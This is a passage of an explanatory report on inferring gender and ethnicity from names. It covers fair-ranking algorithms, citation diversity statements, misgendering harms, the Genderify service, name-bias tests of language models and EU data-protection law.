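Suppose the employer in the hiring audit wants to close the gap between women and men. It has only the tool's labels, so it sees hiring rates of 21.9 per cent for people labelled "woman" and 26.7 per cent for people labelled "man". To make the rates equal, it hires 17 more people labelled "woman", picked at random from those it had rejected. On average, 14 of them are women and 3 are men. None are among the 215 women whom the tool labelled "man". This closes the measured gap, but the employer has now hired 22.8 per cent of the women and 30.6 per cent of the men, so the true gap is still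 almost 8 points, down from 10.

*Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves with counterexamples that equal outcomes for inferred groups do not guarantee equal outcomes for the true groups, even if a tool always picks the most probable group for each person.

### Re-ranking candidates

A recruiter who searches for candidates online may read only the top of the ranked list. LinkedIn's researchers developed an algorithm, DetConstSort, to make the top of such lists more representative. For every position *k*, it ensures that each group fills at least its target share of the first *k* places, rounded down. It also moves candidates with higher scores up as far as this rule allows.

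Suppose a site ranks eight candidates by score as A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H, where the first four are men and the last four are women. To meet a target of half women, the algorithm changes the order to A, E, B, F, C, G, D, H. If a tool mislabels C as a woman and E as a man, the order becomes A, C, B, F, D, G, E, H. Half of the top four are then labeled as women, but three of the four are men. C takes the second place that E would have had with correct labels, and E falls to seventh, two places below her original rank.

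*When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson, 2021) tested the algorithm on three real lists: 3,251 chess players ranked by rating, 3,308 American start-up founders ranked by money raised, and 1,115 equestrian athletes ranked by international standing. The sources gave each person's self-identified gender, recorded only as male or female. For race, the researchers showed photographs to three online workers and took the majority's judgement as correct, so these labels reflect perceived race.

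They compared the original rankings with the algorithm's output when it had the correct labels and when it had inferred ones. The inferred labels came from five tools. Genderize.io inferred gender from names, while ethnicolr, NamePrism and EthCNN, a neural network, inferred race from names. DeepFace inferred both gender and race from photographs.

For the chess players, rankings based on inferred labels were much less fair than those based on correct ones, and the combination of EthCNN and Genderize.io did worse than no intervention. EthCNN labelled 15 White men and two Asian men as Hispanic, and three Hispanic men as White. As a result, Hispanic men had a smaller share of the top places than in the original ranking. The tools also labelled some highly rated men as women, so the algorithm did less to move actual women up.

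The original ranking of founders was already fairly balanced. NamePrism labelled three highly ranked Black men as Asian or White, so the list appeared to have too few Black men near the top. The algorithm then moved two low-ranked Black men to very high positions, which left Black men overrepresented.

Inferred labels worked better for the equestrian athletes, giving overall results closer to those with correct labels. But most of the tools confused Asian and White men, and Asian men remained underrepresented. Some White women rose sharply because a tool had mistaken them for Asian men.

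Several of these results depend on only a few people, so the same tools could help or harm different groups on another list. Ghosh and colleagues also ran simulations with a range of error rates. More errors made the rankings less fair, sometimes less fair than with no adjustment. But the average quality of the candidates near the top hardly changed, so a company that monitored only quality would not notice the problem. The researchers advise against using inferred labels in fair-ranking algorithms unless the labels are extremely accurate.

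### Allowing for uncertain labels

An algorithm can use the tool's probabilities instead of hard labels. *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes* (Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2022) adds 0.7 to the count of women for a candidate with a 70 per cent chance of being a woman, and limits the expected number of people from each group at each position.

The limits have to be looser near the top of the list, because nobody can guarantee balance among a few people with ambiguous names. If every candidate has a 50 per cent chance of being a woman, the first two will have the same gender half the time, however the algorithm orders them.

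The researchers first tried this on invented data in which 40 per cent of the labels for the minority group were wrong, compared with 10 per cent for the majority. They scored rankings from 0 to 1, where 1 is the fairest. The unadjusted ranking scored about 0.75. Ordinary fair-ranking algorithms scored 0.68 or less when set to enforce nearly equal representation, while the new method reached 0.81.

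They then used the chess data from the 2021 study, with gender and race inferred from names. This time every method was fairer than no intervention. The new method scored about 0.67 and the ordinary methods about 0.61.

The two chess tests had different targets, which may explain their different results. In the 2021 study, the target was each group's share of the population, with the races kept separate. Mehrotra and Vishnoi combined all non-White players into one group and aimed for equal numbers of White men, White women, non-White men and non-White women. Only 18 per cent of the players were non-White, so the original ranking was probably far from this target, and reranking with even rough labels could bring it closer.

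Using probabilities doesn't help everyone. A woman whose name usually belongs to men still counts mostly as a man. The 2021 study also warns that such methods are fair only on average, over many rankings. That may be acceptable for online dating, but it doesn't help a candidate who loses a place on the only list a recruiter reads.

Some remedies need no labels. Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023), in *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, compared 14 programs that sort people into categories, using four datasets and adding errors to the recorded sex. Four did consistently well. Two were ordinary fairness programs, one was designed to tolerate wrong labels, and one used no demographic data. Programs of the last kind give extra weight during training to the cases they get wrong, to try to help disadvantaged groups. The best program varied between datasets, and the test covered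 only two sexes. A company would still need some reliable labels to check whether the program had worked.

When an audit is used to choose between remedies, its recommendation can change by chance. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* therefore compares how often the recommendation changes when labels go missing with how often it changes between two runs that have complete labels but different random settings. Without the second rate, a reader can't tell how much of the first is due to the missing labels.

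### Citation diversity statements

Inferred labels can also influence whose work researchers cite. FORRT's online glossary entry *Citation Diversity Statement* describes a short paragraph that some authors add to their papers. In it, they explain why diverse citations matter, give a percentage breakdown of their reference list, describe how they calculated it and the method's limits, and commit to fairer practice. Authors usually get the percentages by running the names in their reference list through a gender tool.

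Publishers present citation diversity statements as a mild intervention. Gendle (2025), in *What is a citation diversity statement?*, calls them a "nudge" and explains that Springer Nature makes them optional and ignores them when evaluating papers. Others object to the idea itself. Shaw (2025), in *When ‘Diverse Citations’ Replace Diverse Ideas*, criticises one journal's guidelines for asking authors to point out imbalances between demographic groups and confirm that they tried to cite a diverse range of people.

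Early evidence suggested that the statements worked. The American Physical Society (2023) reported an analysis of a year's data from journals that publish them. It found no average citation imbalance in papers with a statement. But an average for women can hide differences between women whose names a tool recognises and those whose names it does not.

Wang and colleagues looked for such differences in a study published in August 2026. They searched for papers that cited either of two sources usually mentioned in the statements, read the 510 results and found 239 research articles with a statement. They matched these to papers without a statement from the same journals by field, team size, and the first author's region and inferred gender. This left 216 papers with statements and 432 without. They then used gender-guesser to infer the gender of each reference's first and last authors, and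 Ethnea to infer the origin of their names, across 40,719 references.

Women's names made up 30.8 per cent of those cited in papers with statements and 23.8 per cent in the others. After adjusting for factors such as field and year, the researchers found these differences:

| Names cited | Difference in papers with statements (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Women's | +7.1 |
| Men's | +1.1 (could be chance) |
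| No gender inferred | −8.6 |
| English | +6.1 |
| Chinese | −3.2 |
| Japanese | −1.0 |
| Arab | −0.8 |

The higher share of women's names was therefore offset by a lower share of names that gender-guesser could not label, rather than by a lower share of men's names. The same team's check of 4.5 million scientists found that the tool labels far fewer Chinese and Korean names than English ones. Wang and colleagues call the resulting inequality the "legibility gap". Efforts to help women mainly benefit those whose names are recognisably female in English.

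### What the citation data can't show

These figures don't show that the statements caused the differences, because authors chose whether to write one. The matching accounted for where the first author worked but not the authors' ethnic origin. If researchers of Chinese origin cite more Chinese colleagues and are less likely to write statements, papers with statements would contain fewer Chinese names even if the statements had no effect.

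Papers with statements also cited about 1 percentage point fewer Hispanic names, which usually indicate gender clearly, so difficulty in inferring gender from names does not explain the whole pattern. These papers may draw more on English-speaking research for other reasons.

Another problem is that the researchers measured the result with the same kind of tool whose effects they were studying. Gender-guesser can't label most East Asian names, so the data show only that papers with statements cite fewer people with these names, women and men together. That doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that women with East Asian names receive fewer citations in these papers.

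The gain for women as a whole is also uncertain. If women made up 30 per cent of the people with unlabelled names, they would account for 2.6 points of the 8.6-point drop, and the true gain would be 4.5 points instead of 7.1. If they made up half, the gain would be 2.8 points. These estimates assume that gender-guesser labelled the other names correctly.

### Two experiments on choosing scholars

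To test cause and effect, Wang and colleagues asked 750 people in the United States to choose academics for a real Facebook advertisement. Each participant saw profiles of 24 men and 6 women from Britain, Italy, Germany, China, South Korea and Thailand. Each profile gave the scholar's first name in Latin letters, field, research interests, job titles and the university that awarded their latest degree.

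Participants chose six scholars and then received three facts about their choices, such as the percentage who worked in the sciences. For a randomly selected half of the participants, one of the facts was the percentage of women. Everyone then chose a seventh scholar.

The information about gender raised the share of participants who chose a Western woman from 10.8 to 21.1 per cent. The share who chose an Eastern woman rose from 8.2 to 10.8 per cent, which could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant, but not strongly so (*p* = 0.035).

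American participants might simply have been unfamiliar with Asian names, so the team repeated the experiment with 1,500 people from China, South Korea, Italy and Germany, of whom 1,443 finished. Each list had one woman and five men from each of these countries. These are the shares of participants whose seventh choice was a woman from each region:

| Participants | Woman chosen | Without gender feedback | With gender feedback |
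|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and Germany | Western | 7.8% | 25.3% |
| Italy and Germany | Eastern | 9.2% | 11.5% |
| China and South Korea | Western | 7.8% | 17.7% |
| China and South Korea | Eastern | 8.1% | 9.0% |

Across all participants, choices of Western women rose from 7.8 to 21.4 per cent, while the change for Eastern women was again small enough to be due to chance. The feedback did not make Chinese participants significantly more likely than others to choose Chinese women, nor South Koreans significantly more likely than others to choose South Korean women.

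Random assignment makes these results much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the citation data. The feedback helped Western women more than Eastern women, and being from the same region as the scholars did not remove the difference. Eastern women's chances still rose slightly in both experiments, so neither found that they were worse off in absolute terms. The 95 per cent confidence intervals include gains for them of up to about 7 points in the first experiment and 5 in the second.

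The legibility explanation is plausible, because Chinese participants saw the same Latin spellings as everyone else, without the Chinese characters that can indicate gender. A more direct test would show some participants the names in Chinese characters or add pronouns to the profiles. If legibility is the cause, the feedback should help Eastern women more under those conditions.

### From human readers to software

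The experiments tested people, not software, as readers of names. The organisers already knew each scholar's gender, so the percentages in the feedback did not depend on a gender tool. Participants had to work out for themselves which of the remaining scholars were women.

Software can create a similar incentive by the way it calculates the share of women cited. Suppose an author's reference list names 100 people, and a tool labels 24 of them as women. Adding a woman with a recognisable name raises the reported share to 24.8 per cent. Adding a woman called Wei, whose name the tool can't label, lowers it to 23.8 per cent. An author who wants a higher figure therefore has a reason not to cite her.

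The same problem could affect hiring. Wang and colleagues list SeekOut, a recruiting service, among the platforms that infer gender from names. SeekOut has a filter that lets employers search for women. If such a filter fails to recognise a woman's name as female, an employer using it to hire more women will not see her profile.

Better labels would reduce the problem. Rice University's *Study examines use of AI for responsible research practices* describes a 2025 test in which 27 language models wrote reports on the diversity of reference lists. Several were nearly 99 per cent accurate on almost 200 authors who had reported their own demographics. But a sample that small can include only a few people from each naming culture, so the overall figure is weak evidence of how accurate the models are for Chinese women.

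Authors can also check uncertain labels by looking people up. *Heartbeat‐Evoked Responses in M/EEG*, a review of how the brain responds to heartbeats, used Gender API to label the first and last authors of 132 papers. When the tool's probability was below 80 per cent, the reviewers searched for the person's publicly stated pronouns, and they had to leave out only two papers. This search can show that an author called Wei is a woman if her pronouns are online, but it doesn't correct wrong labels with a probability of 80 per cent or more, because the reviewers didn't check those.

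## The harm of being labelled, and whether to infer at all

If a tool labels a woman called Wei as a man, the count of women is one too low. Wei herself may object to being labelled a man, or to a stranger classifying her at all. A more accurate tool would mislabel fewer women, but it would still classify people without asking them. Critics and defenders of name-based inference disagree about how much that matters.

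### Distress and disrespect

Misgendering is a long-standing form of bullying, and Lockhart and colleagues cite research linking it to poorer health and to violence. That research mostly concerns encounters between people, so it doesn't show that a label in a researcher's spreadsheet has the same effect.

They also cite a 2018 study by Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham as evidence that people find misgendering by an algorithm more harmful than misgendering by another person. Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, describes that study as interviews with trans people about the prospect of software that recognises gender, so the interviews record how people expected to feel. Their answers are worth taking seriously, partly because a person who misgenders someone can learn from the mistake. Lockhart and colleagues cite a finding that people who discover they have misgendered someone rely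 less on such guesses afterwards.

X, formerly Twitter, assigns a gender to users who haven't stated one, based on their profile and activity, so a name is at most part of its evidence. *User perceptions of misgendering algorithms* (Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,523 users in November 2023. The researchers asked the 720 or so who had not given a gender when they registered to look up the one X had assigned them and say whether it was right. X had misgendered 13 per cent of the female users and 7 per cent of the male ones. It had misgendered 40 per cent of the 86 users whom the researchers classed as not cisgender, compared with 6 per cent of the rest.

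Of the users who took a side, about three quarters disagreed that the site should assume their gender. Misgendered users had 37 per cent lower odds than other users of giving a more favourable answer to that question, and 68 per cent lower odds when asked how they felt about being unable to remove their gender from the site.

The wrong label may not explain all of this difference. The researchers adjusted for sex and sexual orientation but not for gender expression. Users who are not cisgender were more likely to have a wrong label, and they might dislike the policy whatever label they had. The survey also measured opinions of a policy, not distress. Some users who wrote about harm were thinking of other people. One said the practice didn't bother them but could be quite harmful to a trans person. Another user, whom X had labelled male, posted mainly about research and politics and asked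 whether X considered these male activities.

### Loss of control

Many users in the survey objected on privacy grounds, and many were surprised that X assigned a gender at all. On a computer, they had to go through five steps and enter their password to see the label. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues found no way to see it in the mobile app. To correct a wrong label, a user has to tell X their gender, which some people prefer not to do.

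Someone whose name a researcher looks up in Genderize.io has even less control, because nobody tells them about the lookup. Publishing under initials may not keep an author's gender private either, because some researchers look up the middle name instead.

### Erasure of non-binary people

Keyes read 58 papers, published between 1995 and 2017, on software that recognises gender from faces, and 12 papers that used such software to study how people interact with computers. The papers consistently treated gender as binary, fixed for life and visible in the body. Keyes says this erases trans people, who have to fight for inclusion in everything from medical records to bathrooms when designers forget that they exist.

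Only part of this criticism applies to names, because a name is not a physical trait and people can change it. But most gender tools still use only two categories, and those built on birth records treat a person's category as fixed.

The most direct consequence of sorting names into only two genders is that non-binary people disappear from the results, so an audit can miss an employer that rejects all of them. Lockhart and colleagues suggest that tools that do this may also reinforce the belief that gender is binary. This is plausible, but much harder to measure than the absence of non-binary people from the results.

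### Former names

Many transgender people change their first name and want others to stop using the old one, which they often call a deadname. *Publishers changing the names of trans people in their own work* (Tanenbaum, 2021) describes how former names follow researchers through their careers because their old papers still carry them. According to PinkNews' *A trans academic asked her publishers to change her name* (2020), Tanenbaum asked 15 publishers to correct their records and all refused. She pointed out that a public link between her former and current names could put her in danger, since 15 countries criminalise trans people's gender identity or expression. She also helped write the first trans-inclusive name-change policy that a major publisher adopted.

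Researchers sometimes publish the lists of names they have run through a gender tool, and these lists, rather than the tool itself, can reveal people's former names. A woman who once published under a man's name may appear on such a list under that name, labelled male.

### Danger from ethnic and religious labels

Labels for ethnicity or religion can help a government or mob find its targets. Gautam and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act tries to limit such uses but cannot stop authoritarian governments elsewhere, and they cite work on China's surveillance of the Uyghurs.

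Greater accuracy makes this harm worse, because fewer members of the persecuted group escape detection.

### Genderify

In July 2020 a company launched Genderify, a service that guessed gender from a name, username or email address, and withdrew it about a week later. Genderify's creator, Arevik Gasparyan, had promoted it for analysing customers and dividing up marketing lists.

Users soon discovered that adding a title to a name could change the gender Genderify inferred. According to The Verge's *Service that uses AI to identify gender based on names* (2020), it gave "Meghan Smith" a 60 per cent chance of being female but "Dr. Meghan Smith" a 76 per cent chance of being male. Synced's *AI-Powered ‘Genderify’ Platform Shut Down After Bias-Based Backlash* (2020) reports that it rated the word "professor" 98.4 per cent male and "stupid" 61.7 per cent female. It also gave Gasparyan, who is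 a woman, a more than 91 per cent chance of being a man, according to The Register's *Someone made an AI that predicted gender from email addresses, usernames* (2020).

Most researchers avoid the mistake with "Dr." by removing titles before looking up a name, as the British study of research impact did. Genderify had other faults, such as rating "Mrs Joan smith" 94 per cent male.

The company behind Genderify told The Register that other firms had offered similar technology for six years, and asked whether anybody had heard of a person harmed by it. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told the newspaper that a trans man might see advertisements for stereotypically feminine products, or that people might miss a job advertisement because software had misgendered them. People who never see an advertisement have no reason to complain about it, so the lack of known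 victims is weak evidence that these services are harmless. But neither news report identifies anyone whom Genderify harmed.

The company blamed the hostile reception for its decision to close. Similar services, including Genderize.io, are still in use.

### A published list of authors

Another list attracted much less attention but lasted much longer. In 2012 Vogel and Jurafsky studied gender among 10,464 researchers in natural language processing. They labelled most of the researchers by hand, using personal knowledge, photographs and lists of names. They then published the names, each labelled male or female.

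Gautam and colleagues report that the published list misgenders some scientists and shows the former names of others, and that some of those affected have spoken about the harm. Saif Mohammad nevertheless reused the list in a 2020 study of gender gaps in the field. Van Buskirk and colleagues used the list as one of the 36 sources for their tool and one of their three test datasets.

Another of Van Buskirk and colleagues' test datasets came from a survey in which academics stated their own gender, under an agreement with a research ethics board. The researchers kept those answers private and released an artificial dataset with the same overall totals. The people who had agreed to give their gender therefore had more protection than the people whom strangers had labelled without asking.

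### The objection in principle

Gautam and colleagues think it is unacceptable to infer someone's identity from their name. Three of the four researchers are trans, and they say that popular tools probably can't interpret their names. They object partly because the tools make errors, an argument that better tools would weaken. They also object on grounds of autonomy and dignity, which would apply even to a tool that made no mistakes.

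On this view, people have the authority to say what their own gender is, so it is wrong to assign it without asking them, even if the guess is correct. In the same way, it would be wrong for a clerk to cast an absent voter's ballot, even if he guessed the voter's choice correctly.

Mihaljević, Tullney and colleagues argued in 2019 that studies of who publishes can include all genders only if researchers stop using names and photographs as proxies for gender. Lockhart and colleagues quote this with approval and say the same about race. They add that researchers are generally content not to infer sexuality, disability or class from names, although that information might be useful.

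This comparison shows that accuracy isn't enough to justify inference. If a tool could identify gay people from their names without error, many people would still object to its use. But unlike sexuality, gender is something most people reveal to strangers every day, and many parents choose a name partly to announce it. The Verge observes that people constantly guess gender from names, sometimes wrongly, and objects to Genderify mainly for automating the practice. People can correct a wrong guess in conversation, but not a label they don't know about, which others may copy for years. These reasons count strongly against keeping a label for each person, but less strongly against a brief calculation that keeps none.

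### What goes unmeasured without inference

Mohammad accepted that inferring gender from names can misgender people, but weighed this against the benefits of detecting social categories. Van Buskirk and colleagues see compelling arguments both for and against inferring gender. It can reveal large inequalities, such as the underrepresentation of women in academic hiring, but it will misgender some individuals. If researchers do infer gender, Van Buskirk and colleagues think the method should be open, not-for-profit and clear about its principles. They are particularly wary of paid services, which they say companies design for purposes such as targeted advertising.

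They reflect this concern in their wording, writing that a person "is gendered female" rather than "is female" to show that someone is doing the classifying. This is more accurate, but it doesn't help someone who is mislabelled.

The tax-audit study is a better example in defence of inference than any study of authors. Without inferring race from names and addresses, the researchers could hardly have found that the US tax authority audited Black taxpayers about three to five times as often as others. The interviews and case studies that Gautam and colleagues recommend instead could show what an audit is like for a Black taxpayer, but not how much more often Black taxpayers face one. Refusing to infer race would have harmed the people whom the audits disadvantaged.

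This defence works only if the researchers can't get the information by asking. Most authors on the 2012 list were working scientists, and the researchers could have surveyed them. The defence also requires a method that can detect the inequality in question. Genderize.io misgenders so many Chinese women that it is a poor way to find out how they fare.

Fairness between groups is also a problem. A study of women in science may help women in general, but it usually produces no findings about non-binary people. Gautam and colleagues reject such collateral damage, especially when researchers justify it in the name of fairness. The objection is weaker for the tax study, where the Black taxpayers whom the method most needed to identify were also the people who stood to gain.

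### Whether totals avoid the harm

Many people who dislike labelling individuals accept a rough count of a group. In the artificial intelligence newsletter *Import AI 208*, Clark (2020) criticised Genderify because any such tool must misclassify a substantial share of people. But he thought it might be acceptable to scan the names of all the academics in a country for a basic idea of the gender gap.

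Totals can be accurate even when many individual labels are wrong. Van Buskirk and colleagues built a tool whose labels differ from recorded ones about 4 per cent of the time, which would affect about 400 people on a list as long as the one from 2012. Yet they estimated that 73.2 per cent of the authors on that list were men, close to the 72.7 per cent in the list's own labels.

Publishing only totals removes some harms but not others, and they are not the same ones that greater accuracy removes:

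| Harm | If every label were correct | If researchers released only totals |
|---|---|---|
| Distress at a wrong label | Gone | Rare, because few people would learn of their label |
| Erasure of non-binary people | Gone, but only with more than two categories | Unchanged |
| Exposure of a former name | Unchanged | Gone |
| Danger to a persecuted group | Greater | Smaller, though totals can also be sensitive |
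| Loss of control | Unchanged | Smaller, but still nobody has asked |

The benefits of releasing only totals depend on what happens to the labels used to calculate them. Vogel and Jurafsky wanted to compare women and men as groups, and the list of named individuals was a by-product. If they had deleted it, nobody could have reused it. Software that adds up probabilities and then erases them, as LinkedIn's does, offers better protection than a promise not to publish them.

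A study can also use individual labels without publishing them. Lockhart and colleagues warn against using each person's inferred gender as a variable in a regression, because the errors are related to other characteristics, such as race and disability. They would accept an estimate of the share of sociology authors who are men, provided the researchers had surveyed some of those authors to measure the error.

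### Experiments in which the name is the subject

Most critics accept using names for one purpose, to study how people react to them. In a résumé experiment, researchers send employers invented applications that differ only in the name and compare the responses. No real person is labelled, and the experiment measures employers' reactions to the name itself. The best-known example is Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 study, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*

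Gautam and colleagues accept studies of how people perceive names and tests of what language models associate with names. They are less comfortable with experiments that treat a set of invented people as exclusively female because of their names. This harms no individual, but they think it reinforces the idea that names determine gender.

Researchers test language models similarly, by swapping names in otherwise identical requests. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) tested five models small enough to run on their own computers. They wrote 30 sentences with a blank for a name, such as one about someone filling out taxes for 2025, and asked each model which of two names fitted better. The names came from lists of the 500 most popular American names for girls and for boys in the 1980s and the 2010s. To separate the effect of gender from that of age,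 half of the pairs had the same gender but came from different decades, and the other half came from the same decade but had different genders.

Name order had the biggest influence on the 300,000 answers. The odds of choosing the first name were between 2.5 and 22 times the odds of choosing the second, depending on the model. The researchers had randomised the order, so this didn't favour any group. After order, gender had the largest effect, followed by age, popularity and race. All five models tended to avoid typically male names. The paper concludes that all five also leaned towards names typical of White people, but in its regression Llama and Gemma leaned slightly away from them.

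The preference for older names is not necessarily bias, because some of the sentences were about a 45th birthday or a 20th high school reunion, and a name popular in the 1980s is a better guess for such a person. Results can also change with the task. Bhetwal and colleagues cite one study in which a model preferred men's names for leading a management workshop, and another in which models favoured job candidates with names typical of White women. Their own test made models choose between two names in a short sentence, which they acknowledge reveals associations but does not measure harm in real decisions.

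### What a swapped name changes

A name can suggest several things at once, so the effect of swapping one name for another may not be due to race or gender alone. In Germany, for example, people associate the name Kevin with a lower social class. If an employer prefers Emily to Lakisha, the reason could be race, an assumption about class, or both.

Names can suggest class as well as race, and whether this matters in a hiring experiment depends on the question. If researchers want to know whether applicants called Lakisha are at a disadvantage, the experiment shows this whatever the employer's reason. If they want to know how much of the disadvantage is due to race, they need names that suggest different races but similar class backgrounds. They can choose these by first asking people what each name suggests.

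Common sense is a poor guide to what names reveal about class. Among the social scientists whom Lockhart and colleagues surveyed, the link between parents' education and the tool's errors on race was opposite for Black and Indian respondents. The paper is inconsistent about which group showed which link. According to its discussion section, the tool recognised Black respondents more often if a parent had a PhD, but according to its results section, it recognised them less often. The safest conclusion is that the link between education and names differs between groups.

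A name's popularity can also affect the result. Popular names appear more often in language models' training data, and four of the five models that Bhetwal and colleagues tested clearly favoured them. If the Black names in a test are rarer than the White ones, part of an apparent racial preference may be a preference for familiar names. The researchers therefore included popularity in their regression. They also found that the number of pieces into which a model splits a name made no difference.

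### When a name outweighs a pronoun

Names can also affect what a model infers about someone whose pronouns are in the text. Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Do They Understand Them?*, gave five models short passages that combined a name with a pronoun, such as "he", "she" or "xe", a newer pronoun that some non-binary people use. Some names matched the pronoun and others conflicted with it. The models had to use the pronoun to say whether the person was most likely male, female or non-binary.

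These are the shares of answers that followed the pronoun:

| Model | "He", male name | "He", female name | "She", male name | Newer pronoun, male name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 98.2% | 98.6% | 99.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 98.5% | 41.7% | 91.5% | 98.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 70.1% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 96.5% | 75.7% | 63.1% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 98.3% | 52.8% | 81.9% | 77.6% |

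GPT-4o's answers almost always matched the pronoun. Claude 4 Sonnet's matched it for 98.5 per cent of the passages that used "he" with a male name, but for only 41.7 per cent of those that used "he" with a female name. The name clearly changed Claude's answers, but the table doesn't show whether the wrong answers were "female" or "non-binary". "Non-binary" would mean that the model had based its answer on the conflict between the name and the pronoun.

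The test also assumes that pronouns reveal gender identity, which isn't true of everyone. Tang and colleagues used models available in July 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. Even so, a researcher who gives a language model someone's biography can't assume that the model will prioritize the pronouns in it over the person's name.

### Applying the guidance to one project

Lockhart and colleagues offer five principles for deciding whether and how to infer. Suppose a scientific society wants to know whether the share of women among its invited speakers has risen over twenty years. Its programmes list 3,000 speakers by name and institution. It plans to run the first names through Genderize.io and publish only the percentage of women for each year. The principles would apply as follows:

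1. **Refuse if inference isn't justified.** If the society only wants to invite more women next year, it needs the current share, which it can get by asking current speakers.
2. **Match the method to the mechanism.** Names suit studies of how others categorise people, such as whether journals treat authors with East Asian names differently from those with British ones. The society's organisers probably know many of the people they invite, so the name is not what they react to.
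3. **Use knowledge of the particular population.** The society could take account of where its speakers come from and roughly when they were born.
4. **Use only groups for which the tool is accurate.** This would exclude most Chinese speakers, so the society could draw no conclusions about them.
5. **Use only totals, and check them on the population in question.** The society already plans to publish only totals, but it would have to survey some of the speakers.

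Lockhart and colleagues say the right principle depends on the data and the question, so a project doesn't have to follow all five. The society's plan does badly on the second but could satisfy the fifth.

The survey matters because the mix of speakers may have changed. Suppose the share of women rose from 20 to 30 per cent while the share of Chinese speakers rose from zero to half. At the error rates Lockhart and colleagues found, the tool would show a rise of about 7.6 points instead of 10.

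Gautam and colleagues give researchers questions instead of principles. The first is whether they want to study names or people. The society wants to study people, so Gautam and colleagues would reject its plan unless the society asked the speakers themselves. They also ask which aspect of names or people matters, what the context is, and whether the research question requires software that processes names. The society is interested in speakers' gender identity, across many countries and two decades, and it doesn't need such software for anyone it can contact.

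They next ask what harms could result and how the researchers can reduce them, whether the work describes how people use categories or prescribes how they should, and whether it strengthens or redistributes power. The society could delete the individual labels, but its results would still omit non-binary speakers. If it then set a target for the share of women and used the tool to check progress, the tool's labels would determine who counted as a woman, a decision the speakers could make themselves if the society asked them.

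Both sets of guidance would let the society ask its recent speakers, but they differ over earlier speakers who have died or whom it can't reach. Lockhart and colleagues' fifth principle would allow an estimate for them, checked against the speakers who can still answer, while Gautam and colleagues would not allow one. The estimate would show only how the past compares with the present, so the society has little reason to make it unless a decision depends on that comparison.

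## What the law permits, and how to ask people instead

The scientific society also has to obey the law, which varies by country and by kind of label. In the European Union, it would need a stronger legal reason to infer its speakers' ethnicity than their gender. In the United States, the rules vary by industry. Lenders infer race because they generally can't ask for it. Colorado plans to have insurers infer it, but New York City doesn't accept inferred labels in audits of hiring software.

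### Inferred ethnicity in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers all information about identifiable people, including their names. Article 9 bans the use of "special categories" of data unless an exception applies. These include data revealing racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health or sexual orientation, but not gender. Britain has a closely related law. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says in *What is special category data?* that gender reassignment may fall into a special category if it reveals something about a person's health.

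Many surnames hint at ethnic origin, so a list of names may be sensitive data. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in 2022, in a case about Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests, which the authorities published online. The declarations named each official's partner. A partner's name isn't sensitive in itself, but it can reveal the official's sexual orientation. *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, a summary by the law firm Matheson, quotes the court as applying Article 9 to information that emerges from "deduction or cross-referencing". Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* points out that the ruling also covers data that indirectly reveal ethnic origin or religion. In 2024 the court held that an order for non-prescription medicine counts as health data even if the medicine is only probably for the customer.

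Neither case involved software that infers ethnicity from names, but such software makes the kind of deduction the court described. Under the ICO guidance, a company that only keeps its customers' names isn't using special category data, but one that sets out to infer ethnicity from those names is, however uncertain the result. The rule would therefore still apply to BISG, which estimates race from surname and address, even though it produces probabilities instead of labels. The guidance doesn't bind EU countries, and the ICO's *Special category data* page says it is under review because of a British law passed in June 2025.

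The EU has considered narrowing its definition of sensitive data. IAPP's *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act* describes a leaked draft that would have protected only data that "directly revealed" a sensitive characteristic, which might have excluded ethnicity inferred from a surname. The Commission left the change out of its final proposal, according to Brandstätter's *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched* (2025). On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that member states had agreed their position on the wider package. Negotiation with the European Parliament comes next (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the existing definition still applies.

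A European researcher who wants to infer ethnicity therefore needs one of the exceptions to Article 9. Explicit consent is one, but a researcher who can ask for consent can usually ask for the person's ethnicity too. Another covers scientific research and statistics, with safeguards set by EU or national law.

### Accuracy and the right to correction

The GDPR requires personal data, including gender and ethnic labels, to be accurate, and it gives people the right to have errors corrected. The ICO applies this accuracy requirement to inferred data that affect how an organisation treats people.

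In *Deldits* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that an authority keeping a public register must correct inaccurate data about gender identity. The authority may ask for reasonable evidence, but not for proof of surgery. According to the court's *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), an Iranian known as VP received refugee status in Hungary in 2014 because he was transgender. His medical certificates gave his gender identity as male, but the asylum authority registered him as female. In 2022 it refused to change the entry because he had not proved that he had had surgery.

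The official notice of the EU Court of Justice's ruling, *Case C-247/23, Deldits* (2025), treats VP's entry as incorrect from the day it went into the register, so the right to correction doesn't depend on a change in the person's circumstances. A label from a name tool can also be wrong from the first day.

The court also held that the accuracy of data depends on why an organisation collected it. If a register exists to identify people, its gender entries should probably reflect the gender those people live as. By the same reasoning, labelling a man called Andrea "woman" is inaccurate in a count of women scientists. The same label could be accurate in an audit of CV screening if it means only that recruiters would take his name for a woman's.

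*Deldits* concerned a public register, and a researcher's spreadsheet may be treated differently. The GDPR lets countries exempt research from the right to correction where that right would seriously impair the work. Researchers who take names from an existing list also needn't notify everyone on it if that would require disproportionate effort, so many people will never learn they have a label to correct. National courts may not follow the ruling consistently. EU Law Analysis (2026), a legal blog, criticises a later Hungarian decision for treating the birth registry as the only lawful source of data on sex.

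### The exception for detecting bias

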